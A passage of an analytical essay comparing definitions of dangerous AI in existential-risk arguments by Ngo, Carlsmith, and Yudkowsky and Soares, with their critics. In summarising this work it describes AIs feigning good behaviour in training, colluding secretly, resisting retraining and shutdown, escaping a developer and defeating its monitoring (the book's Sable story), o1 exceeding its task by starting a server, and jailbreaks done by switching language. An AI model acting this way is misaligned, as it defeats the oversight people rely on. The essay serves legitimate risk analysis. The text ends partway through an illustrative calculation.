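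A collective's capability is limited by how well its members work together. Ngo expects AGIs to be better than us at many of the skills needed for this, such as using language and understanding other minds. They could also make their promises more credible in ways humans can't, for example by sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect.

AGIs that had mostly practised cooperating in training would probably act as one agent, while AGIs that had competed might keep trying to outdo each other. Copies of the same AGI should understand one another very well and, Ngo thinks, largely share their goals. Whether they would then cooperate depends on what the goals are. Two copies of a man who wants to save the rainforest have every reason to work together, but if he wants to own a particular house, his copy becomes a rival for it.

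Rivalry within the group would not necessarily protect us. Humanity took over the world without planning to, as many people each tried to gain a little more influence for themselves.

The definition of AGI also doesn't cover the system's goals, so Ngo argues for agency in a separate premise. He describes an agent as a system that is aware of itself, makes plans, judges them by their consequences, gives weight to consequences that are large or far away, has parts that work towards the same goal, and adapts its plans flexibly. Each of these traits comes in degrees. A language model might eventually answer questions that no human can answer while having hardly any of these traits. Ngo still expects commercial pressure to build agents, because an AI that can work out how to reach a goal is more useful than one that has to be told how.

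Another difficulty is that developers will not directly train AGIs to have large-scale goals, because no training exercise lasts thirty years or covers the whole planet. Ngo thinks smaller goals could generalise into large-scale ones, just as some people care about what will happen in a thousand years although evolution never rewarded our ancestors for doing so.

But goals can also stay small in scale. In a discussion below the report, Ngo imagined wanting to put a cup on a table and finding that this somehow required world peace. He would leave the cup where it was, because the goal only made sense in ordinary circumstances. An AGI might treat all its goals this way, but Ngo was unsure whether it would do so by default.

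His argument therefore relies on generalisation twice, first to make the AI capable of tasks it was not trained for, and again to give it ambitions it was not trained to have. One can imagine a system that generalises to new tasks without developing such ambitions. It would be an AGI by Ngo's definition and could run a company very well, but it would not want power over the world.

### The restatement with Chan and Mindermann

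*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gave a shorter version of the case with more evidence from machine learning. It defines an AGI as an AI that applies "domain-general cognitive skills (such as reasoning, memory, and planning)" to reach or exceed human level on a wide range of real-world cognitive tasks. Running a company is still one of the examples, along with writing software and coming up with scientific theories.

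In the paper's notes, "cognitive" excludes tasks that need physical dexterity but includes directing others in physical work, so a system that could manage a building site but not lay bricks could still count as an AGI. "General" means general across tasks that matter in the real world, not all possible tasks, because mathematical results called no free lunch theorems rule out a system that does well on all of them. Ngo and colleagues mention Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition, which averages performance over tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, but they think it is too early to commit to any formal definition.

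The paper still uses the word "superintelligence", but more loosely, to mean AGI that is significantly superhuman. In 2020, Ngo's definition included surpassing humanity's collective achievements. The paper instead predicts that AGIs might do this, partly because they could outnumber the world's billions of human workers if they were much cheaper.

Ngo and colleagues also see some of the danger arising before AGIs become superhuman. They argue that an AGI could already behave well in training only because this helps it reach other goals later. They expect human-level systems to be capable of some secret collusion too, because humans collude all the time. AGIs with superhuman abilities would follow once AGIs had automated the work of building better ones.

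Later revisions changed the evidence more than the definition. An early version illustrated AI systems' knowledge of their own situation with an anecdote about ChatGPT, which made up source code for its own web address that called a language model much like itself. The revised paper reports tests of GPT-4, which correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about systems like itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights, and made no mistakes in judging which news articles could have been in its original training data. The 2022 abstract gave "within the coming decades" as the time when AGI might surpass humans at many tasks. By the time Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they had changed this to "coming years or decades".

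Ngo has since stopped treating AGI as a single threshold, and now prefers to define it by how long humans get to do each task. A "one-minute AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get one minute for each, and one-second, one-day and one-year AGIs are defined the same way. He also now compares systems with experts rather than with ordinary people.

### The bet on generalisation since GPT-3

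In 2020 Ngo's best evidence for the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was right on the broad question of whether one model would do many jobs or each job would need its own program. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that can both debug a program and draft a contract.

It is harder to say how far such models generalise. One of the clearest examples in the revised paper is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then followed them in French as well. It had already seen French in the text it learned from, so only its ability to follow instructions had to generalise. Ngo and colleagues also cite language models that solved longer versions of a problem than those in their later training. Both are real cases of generalisation, but solving a longer version of a problem is a much smaller step than going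 from following instructions in a simulated world to running a company.

Developers have also mixed the two approaches. In the paper, Ngo and colleagues assume that an AGI would first learn from a huge amount of data and then practise a wide range of computer tasks until it was superhuman at most of them. If a model trained this way is good at programming, we can't easily tell how much of that comes from general skill and how much from practice at programming. They also consider AIs that generalise less well than humans, whose developers train them directly on long tasks such as running large organisations. In 2020, Ngo thought roughly this kind of training was too difficult to be worth waiting for.

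If developers can train an AI directly to do a chief executive's job, AGI might arrive with less generalisation than Ngo's definition requires, but his later premises would still depend on some generalisation. Developers can let an AI practise programming or management millions of times, but there is even less data on taking control of a civilisation than on running a company. An AI would have to do it well the first time, using skills it had learned for something else.

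## Carlsmith in 2021: strong at tasks that bring power, able to plan, aware of power

Joseph Carlsmith published his version of the argument in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He thought the existing analysis most similar to his was probably Ngo's. Unlike Ngo's argument, though, Carlsmith's doesn't require human-level AIs to turn into superintelligence. He tries to include in his definition only the properties a system must have before its attempts to gain power could threaten humanity.

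In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the dangerous system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world".
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

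Carlsmith calls this an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

### What each property is for

In a talk to Harvard Effective Altruism in March 2022, Carlsmith described advanced capability as meaning that the systems are "powerful enough to be dangerous if they go wrong". The report's examples of tasks that bring power are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics or war. The system must be able to automate such a task more or less completely. An AI that suggests promising experiments to a team of biologists, for example, has not automated biology.

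Capability alone doesn't make a system seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and is designed to supply two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could seriously harm the other town, but it doesn't threaten the whole future. The AI would be much more worrying if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

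Agentic planning and strategic awareness explain why an AI might seek power. An AI that makes plans has a use for whatever would help them succeed, and one that also understands power can recognize that power would help. Carlsmith therefore limits his version of instrumental convergence to systems with both properties. If such a system makes plans to pursue objectives its designers didn't intend, he expects that by default it will also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances.

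Carlsmith tried to define his terms so that this prediction would hold. A system that could describe the advantages of a bigger computer but never considered them when planning would not count as strategically aware. This makes the step from having goals to seeking power easier to defend, but makes it harder to know whether a given system is an APS system. Carlsmith thinks this is one of the most likely ways his concepts could mislead people. Someone might agree that companies will build "planners" in a loose sense, and then conclude that planners in the strict sense will seek power.

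### Thermostats, Go programs and business plans

Carlsmith models agentic planning on what people do when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco, or work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then do it. Pulling your hand away from a hot stove, by contrast, is more like a reflex. He stresses planning because people readily say a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but are less tempted to say it is planning to.

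Carlsmith counts a system as able to plan if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives, whatever algorithm it runs. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills don't meet this definition. AlphaGo qualifies because it plans its moves using a model of the game. So do MuZero, which has to learn the model itself, and various self-driving cars.

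Carlsmith doesn't think AlphaGo or the self-driving cars of 2021 were strategically aware. As he understood it, the cars combined route planning on a fairly crude map with short-term predictions of what would happen on the road. His rough test is whether a system's models could answer certain questions about as well as a human, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo's model of the Go board can't answer either question.

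Text predictors such as GPT-3 are harder to classify. Writing out a business plan on request doesn't make a system an agentic planner, just as a novelist can work out a murderer's plan without wanting anyone dead. But Carlsmith leaves open that such a system might do something like planning while it produces text, and we can't tell directly from the text. He is also undecided about AlphaStar, which carries out long, complex strategies in the game StarCraft but may not represent their distant consequences.

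A language model may have learned a great deal about money, armies and computers from its training text, but to have strategic awareness it would also have to use that knowledge in making plans.

### What the definition doesn't require

An APS system doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. It could be the best hacker in the world and mediocre at biology, law and chess. Carlsmith calls this an important difference from Bostrom's superintelligence.

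The system doesn't have to be a single program. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program could predict how a plan would affect earnings, another could propose plans with high predicted earnings, and others could divide each plan into tasks and check whether human judges would approve of the plan. None of these programs is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they form a system that plans to do so.

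An APS system can have complicated objectives that vary with the circumstances, and it can plan on some occasions but not others. It may have no objectives until someone gives it a task. It doesn't have to maximise expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and choosing the action with the best average score. Some earlier arguments modelled advanced AI this way, and Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on that model.

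The definition also includes systems that can't modify themselves or learn anything new after deployment, whereas Bostrom's seed AI becomes dangerous by improving itself. An APS system doesn't need long-term goals or control of any machinery. Even a system that can only answer questions might qualify, because it could plan what to say.

The definition doesn't require an AI to maximise utility or rewrite its own code, so showing that future AIs will do neither doesn't show that nobody will build an APS system. But some APS systems will be much less dangerous than others. For example, an AI that cares only about the next five minutes has little reason to spend years gathering influence.

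### Carlsmith's tasks and Bostrom's superpowers

Four of Bostrom's six superpowers have close counterparts among Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power:

| Bostrom's superpower | Closest task in Carlsmith's report |
|---|---|
| Strategising | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Hacking |
| Technology research | Scientific research and engineering |
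| Economic productivity | None |
| Intelligence amplification | None |

Carlsmith offers his tasks only as examples, and he also mentioned economic activity in the 2022 talk. Skill at improving AI could presumably count as research or engineering, but it has no special place in his definition. In Bostrom's scenario, that skill is the superpower that leads to all the others. Carlsmith puts less weight on AIs that repeatedly improve themselves, partly because improvement may require computing power, data and slow experiments in the physical world.

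Carlsmith also requires a system to surpass only the best humans, whereas three of Bostrom's superpowers require it to surpass the rest of civilisation combined. Thousands of systems could each be better than the best human engineer at the same time. Carlsmith accepts that a system could far outperform the best individuals and still lose to groups of people with the best available technology, including other AIs.

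The phrase "in today's world" also ties the threshold to a date, because the tasks that bring power change as society and technology change. For example, a system could be very good at hacking by today's standards but unable to break the computer security of its own time. Carlsmith accepts this imprecision and invites readers who want a more precise definition to use their own.

### Why not "human-level AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence"?

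Carlsmith thinks the usual terms are ambiguous. "AGI", for example, can mean a system that learns as well as humans do, or a method of building AI, such as Ngo's generalisation-based approach. Sometimes, he writes, it just means "the big AI thing". Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is clearer, but people also use a related idea of AI that exceeds all of human civilisation. Carlsmith finds that comparison unclear, especially because civilisation's abilities change over time.

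Carlsmith chose "advanced capabilities" over standards such as AGI or superintelligence mainly because AI could be dangerous without meeting any of them. In his examples, a system that was very good at hacking and copying itself could spread across the world's computers, and one that was very good at biology could design a new virus. A system with good social skills might change the outcome of an election.

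Carlsmith also considers "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term would cover AI that disempowered all humans, but it defines AI by its result. Carlsmith wants to predict whether such a transition will happen, so he needs a term that describes its cause.

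Of the more precise thresholds, Carlsmith prefers the one at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than workers. He uses a lower threshold because he thinks the danger could arise earlier. This lower threshold is closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and he asks readers to remember this when they estimate the risk. The probability that people will be able to build an APS system therefore differs from the probability that they will be able to build something that could defeat humanity.

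Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that part of his case may need a higher threshold. He introduces the argument with the broader view that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and that building agents much more intelligent than us is "playing with fire". Like Ngo, he mentions the comparison between humans and other species, but he calls it "far from airtight" because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet never controlled the fate of mice.

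The footnote adds that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, rather than individuals. AIs could form groups too, but Carlsmith concedes that the broader picture may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his definition implies.

A system that barely meets the definition, such as one that is superb at hacking but ordinary in other fields, is not much like a rival species.

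### The six premises and their probabilities

Because each of Carlsmith's premises assumes the earlier ones, he can simply multiply their probabilities:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
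| Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise.

Carlsmith warned against putting much weight on these numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps could make the overall probability too low. So he restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

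The total covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. It excludes, for example, a catastrophe caused by a power-seeking system that isn't an APS system. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith's 80% estimate for incentives to build APS systems rests mainly on how useful planning and strategic awareness would be for work such as running companies and designing experiments. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do this work without forming an APS system. He is wary of assuming that an AI needs the same abilities as a human to do the same task, because predictions based on that assumption have often been wrong.

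### What the later premises have to show

An APS system may be outstanding at only one or two things, so Carlsmith has to argue separately that such systems could defeat humanity. If the argument were about superintelligence, the definition would already provide much of the support for the premise about disempowerment. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* points out that, with APS systems, the premises about damage and disempowerment depend largely on which tasks the system is good at. It therefore assumes that the system is superhuman at all important tasks, which simplifies the argument but brings the definition much closer to superintelligence.

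Carlsmith considers what power-seeking systems would need, such as money, computing power, secrecy, and factories or people to do physical work. An AI that was very good at hacking might steal a lot of money but still struggle to build anything. He thinks getting from seeking power to keeping it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale, and he gives the premise about disempowerment a probability of only 40%.

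Part of his answer is that many systems could collectively do what no single system could. He notes that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world. He would consider our position tenuous if nearly all the most capable APS systems were seeking power in unintended ways and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. Together, these systems would have the broad abilities that Bostrom's definition requires of one mind, even if each were a specialist.

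Carlsmith's definition doesn't require long-term goals, and this matters most for his premise about building safe systems. He asks only whether a system would seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet, so developers could make it safe by changing its goals, limiting its abilities or controlling its situation. Short-term goals would help, because an AI that cares only about today has no reason to carry out a deception that would benefit it in five years. But he expects demand for systems with longer-term goals, because people will want AIs to run factories and manage long experiments.

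This is partly why Carlsmith gives the premise only a 40% probability. A system that pretends to be safe has to care about being deployed, gain enough from it and avoid detection, and he isn't sure how common that combination will be. He also expects weaker systems to give some warning by seeking power clumsily, while humans can still stop them.

### Would an APS system want that much power?

A strategically aware system can recognize how power would help it, but whether it takes power depends on what else it cares about. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that it isn't enough to show that power would be useful to many agents, or even that many agents would pursue some of it. The argument holds only if they would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals,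 but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Carlsmith had already discussed the objection that humans don't seem especially power-seeking. He replied that most of us face laws, ethical constraints and rivals of similar ability, which deter us from seeking power. Most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Thorstad could accept this, since picking up a cheque needn't hurt anyone. The harder question is whether an AI would seek power if it had to harm people to get it.

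Whether a misaligned AI would try to take over depends on how bad its goals are. Thorstad writes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but would give us little reason to expect a takeover. For that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it accepted disempowering humans to get it. He doubts that errors in training will be so extreme. Many of the known examples of such errors involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research.

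The model's answer shows that it understood what people would want, which Carlsmith's report treats as separate from wanting the same thing. Agents trained to get bananas in a world where they had to understand humans might learn exactly what we meant by good behaviour, and behave well whenever we rewarded them with bananas, but still care only about bananas. Thorstad's test can't rule this out. Still, the definition of an APS system doesn't require extreme goals, so Carlsmith's later premises have to show that some systems will have goals bad enough to lead to a takeover.

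### The 2025 chapter

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (Oxford University Press, 2025). The chapter's premises, which Thorstad reproduces with small changes, refer to "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems". The abstract of the 2021 report used almost the same words. This wording is vaguer than the APS definition because it omits strategic awareness and doesn't specify whom the systems must outperform, but it doesn't raise the threshold to superintelligence.

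*Summary*, an outline of the shorter version, still describes a recognisable APS system, one that can run companies, advance science, push forward political campaigns, and plan well enough to see why power would be useful.

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced the chapter by quoting from its conclusion. There he predicts that "powerful AI agents" will more likely than not become possible and affordable within his lifetime, and puts the risk of permanent disempowerment in that time at more than 10%. He also compares AI to "a second advanced species", potentially much more powerful than ours. His 2021 footnote said that the APS threshold might be too low for this broader picture.

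## Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025: superintelligence again

Four years after Carlsmith lowered the threshold for the dangerous system, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raised it back to superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI. They think people can still prevent this outcome, since no superintelligence exists yet.

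### Three wordings

Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence in three ways. In the introduction they worry about machines "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". They then suggest calling an AI a superintelligence once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Later they define superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" on nearly every prediction or steering problem, except those with little room to improve on human performance.

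| Wording | Whom the AI must outperform | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| "smarter than humanity collectively" | All humans together | Any margin |
| "exceeds every human at almost every mental task" | Each human | Any margin |
| "much more capable than any human" | Each human | A wide margin |

An AI could be slightly better than the best translator at translating, slightly better than the best epidemiologist at tracing diseases, and so on for almost every mental task, without outperforming all humans together. We need few further premises to conclude that we would lose a conflict with an AI smarter than humanity collectively. If the AI only has to beat individuals, the argument also needs a premise about how fast it thinks or how many copies of it are running.

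The "much more capable" wording is the closest to Bostrom's definition, which also requires a wide margin in nearly every field. The exception for problems with no room for improvement resembles part of Yudkowsky's 2016 definition.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. We can judge steering only if we know the target. A driver who ends up at the supermarket has steered badly if she was trying to reach a hospital. Like Bostrom, they think a mind could be superb at both skills and aim at almost anything.

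Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence pursues anything at all. Yudkowsky and Soares count steering as part of intelligence, so their definition includes something close to what Carlsmith treated as a separate condition and Ngo as a separate premise. They use "want" loosely enough to say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. They also argue that training a system to succeed tends to make it pursue success, because persistence helps it succeed. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells one of their examples. OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had failed to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

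A system might be able to steer without having long-term aims. It could steer very well for ten minutes whenever a user asked, and pursue nothing the rest of the time. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper (2025) finds that the book assumes, without saying so, that nobody will soon build a superintelligent AI that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this assumption. Most people who are less worried expect to build a much better ChatGPT, rather than a hostile machine that they then outwit.

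Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* goes further and describes language models as "prediction without steering", with the planning added by conventional software. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online material that prediction and steering blend together, since predicting the physical world may require running experiments. The review replies that this shows only that a system unable to act will predict some things less well. That is a fair reply to the argument about experiments, but o1 started the server without being asked, which is hard to describe as prediction alone.

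### What worried Soares in 2021

Soares had already set Carlsmith's definition aside in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He worried instead about an AI capable of "long and deep cognitive chains, sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". Carlsmith asked for examples of the Scary Stuff, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised Soares's answer as nanotechnology, biotechnology, unlimited hacking, direct hacking of human minds, and unknown ways of exploiting physics.

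This definition sets the threshold by what the AI could achieve. An AI that made a lot of money on the stock market would worry Soares much less than one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He thought such power was limited mainly by the quality of thinking available. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from instructions, so a mind that understood proteins well enough could use ribosomes to make molecular machines. Carlsmith replied that takeover stories are harder to tell without such technologies, for example if the AI has to rely on persuasion or conventional weapons.

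Soares called his concept broader than Carlsmith's. It doesn't require strategic awareness, although Soares expected any AI that killed us to have it. Carlsmith answered that instrumental convergence depends on this awareness.

Soares also thought that an AI needs to do very little to count as planning. A model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme will work mostly on atoms in the middle, though an engineer might care only about the few where the enzyme reacts with something else. To design a molecular machine that works, an AI has to concentrate on what affects the result, and Soares counted that as planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith wondered whether an AI could do such work by something like instinct. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter but may do nothing else to prepare for it, and an AI that planned this rigidly might never think of seeking power. Soares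 agreed that using such an AI would be the best known way to save the world if it worked, but he didn't expect it to.

Soares's concept requires much more ability than Carlsmith's. An AI that was the best persuader in the world could be an APS system, but Soares would not worry about it unless it could also do something catastrophic. He thought ability came in jumps. Someone who has worked out 90% of how a molecular machine will behave can't build one with 90% of the effect. He also thought he could do a lot with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then got steadily better, but he found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing.

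Soares's concept also excluded software copies of human brains and genetically enhanced people, because he had in mind something more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith objected that a definition should leave open whether the system will do what people want. The 2025 book handles this better because its condition about current techniques is separate from its definition of superintelligence, so a superintelligence built in some other way could be harmless.

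### Why aim so high?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. We can easily predict that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human opponent, but not which moves it will make. In the same way, they claim to know that superintelligence would kill us, but not when it will arrive, who will build it or how it would kill us. They argue that the further ahead of us the AI is, the less the result depends on details that nobody can foresee.

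Piper finds this the strongest part of the book and makes the same point from experience as a parent. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that the parents can text each other. They are amazed when an adult sees glue on the floor and on a five-year-old's hands and works out what happened to the missing superglue. Piper thinks many plans to contain a superintelligence resemble five-year-olds trying to steal biscuits.

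Because Yudkowsky and Soares set a high threshold for what counts as dangerous, they can also accept weaker systems. Their online material says people could keep using ChatGPT even under a ban on developing superintelligence, and it also allows for medical AI. If an AI tried to take over but wasn't capable enough to succeed, people could stop it and perhaps learn from the attempt.

But the story in the middle of their book is about a system below their threshold. An AI called Sable escapes from Galvanic, the company that built it, and releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People then turn to the AI for cures. According to AI Frontiers, the story suggests that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat us. Like Ngo's AGIs, it could copy itself easily and think much faster than people. A single moderate genius is not much more capable than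 the most capable humans, so the danger starts below the level Yudkowsky and Soares chose, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

### What has to be true

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, which could be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics allows machines to surpass brains, and that people usually end up building what physics allows. They also consider an intelligence explosion, though they don't know how capable an AI would need to be to start one. Piper accepts that a superintelligence would kill everyone but bets that current projects will produce AIs that are superintelligent only in some respects. That bet would be much less reassuring if the threshold for danger were lower.

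The AI also has to have goals that conflict with our survival, which is why the condition about current techniques matters. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without understanding photosynthesis. Developers can reward good behaviour, but they can't choose the drives that produce it. Prehistoric people who liked sweet food got more energy and were more likely to survive, but once their descendants had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no nutritional value. An AI that learned to make people express approval might similarly find, once it had the power, that drugging them produced more approval than helping them.

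The sucralose example partly explains why Yudkowsky and Soares care so much about ability. An AI's drives may produce good behaviour in training because the AI lacks other ways to satisfy them, and a more capable AI has more ways.

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier questions how much the argument depends on its condition about current techniques. In 2006 Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about AIs that programmers would design by hand. At the time, he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If he still believes this, Collier writes, the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and it hardly matters how people built the earlier systems. She adds that training on human writing may count against the prediction of alien goals, since that writing contains human values and ways of thinking.

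Finally, safety methods that work below the threshold have to fail above it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. They give an example of a method that seemed to work and then failed. In 2022, companies trained their language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get round such training by asking for forbidden content in Portuguese, because the training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

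In that case the failure was survivable, and developers could then fix it. Collier also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for trying to break up a journalist's marriage. But by September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such hostility was extremely rare. She agrees that the methods behind this might not work on much more capable systems, but she objects that the book uses the failures of existing AI as evidence without mentioning that solutions exist too.

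### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier's main criticism is that the argument makes sense only if AI becomes radically different at some point. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will get more than one chance, because they can learn from systems similar to the dangerous one. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass from village idiot to Einstein in almost no time, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time between those levels. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast rise.

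Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but not essential to the argument. He notes that Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humans have lost power. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument didn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They also allow that thousands of superhuman AIs might exist at once, so they don't need to assume that a single AI gets far ahead of the rest.

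Harms explains "one shot" with the example of an asteroid that astronomers notice too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft is relevant, but their first attempt still has to work. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that present safety research is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than saying it is useless.

In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to make everything depend on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that the story still has a sharp break in it. Galvanic has Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time Sable works out how to get past its training and escape. One commenter replied that AIs in the book had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable was just the first one clever enough to succeed. The commenter counted three technical advances behind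 Sable and thought that about as many separate one real generation of models from the next.

If so, Collier asked, why wouldn't lessons from earlier models help contain Sable? Another commenter partly agreed with her, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring at the same time.

Harms offers a better answer than the story does. An AI that can't take over the world may not think about doing so, because it may have no use for such thoughts. The first AI that could succeed might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming. AI ability could then rise smoothly while behaviour changed abruptly, and tests on slightly weaker systems would miss the change. Harms isn't sure this will happen. The possibility is a good reason to distrust methods that have worked only on weaker AIs, but it doesn't show that they will certainly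 fail. Collier objects to that certainty, though she would agree that the chance of us all dying is unacceptably high.

The two also disagree about what a superintelligence could do. Harms says the "It" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". Collier answers that such a machine can take over the world by definition, but a machine could be misaligned and far better than human experts and still be unable to do so. Whether it can depends on how people and other AIs respond as well as on the machine. The biologists she spoke to were very sceptical that an AI could design the kind of organisms in these stories without many slow experiments. Harms's definition of the dangerous system, like Soares's from 2021, includes the power to defeat us. Anyone who uses such a definition has to show separately that the AI people build will have that power.

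### Help from the systems in between

If AI improves gradually, people will have AIs of roughly human ability before they have a superintelligence, and could use them for safety research. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks this period is crucial and that the book skips it. He imagines people and fairly weak AGIs learning to control a stronger one, which then helps them control the next. Bensinger defended the book's argument in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He wrote that slower progress would help only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold.

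In a comment on the reply, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that the work would be insufficient. He argued that people might have help from near-human AIs, and might gain time by controlling untrustworthy ones or making deals with them. He holds this view even though he expects fast progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. He puts the risk from AI at roughly 1–10%, depending on exactly what that risk includes.

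Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, liked the book much more than MacAskill did but had a similar objection. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris expects the world to have changed in important ways by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. He thinks researchers will probably have much more powerful AIs to work with and far more experience of AIs misbehaving. He also thinks the book's arguments about hostile goals are much stronger for AIs vastly beyond us than for barely superhuman ones. This is a problem for the book's choice of threshold, because people will probably encounter the barely superhuman ones first. But Shlegeris also sees substantial risk from AIs well short of the ones in the book, so he sees the systems in between as a source of danger as well as help.

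Mowshowitz rejects the charge that the book relies on a jump in ability, but agrees that the time AI takes to get from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein is a major source of hope. He expects this period to last years rather than decades, and adds that even months could be very useful if people use them well.

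## What a lower threshold gains and what it costs

If barely superhuman AIs arrive before a superintelligence does, an argument with a lower threshold can include the harm those earlier AIs might do. Carlsmith's argument covers any superintelligence that makes plans and understands power, along with many weaker systems. People are more likely to build something in this larger group than a superintelligence, but they might be able to control the weaker systems.

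### A hundred imagined futures

Some invented numbers illustrate how the gain and the drawback are related. Suppose every superintelligent agent also counts as an APS system. People build APS systems with probability 0.8, and if they do, they also build a superintelligence with probability 0.5. The probability of catastrophe is 0.6 if there is a superintelligence and 0.1 if there are only weaker APS systems.

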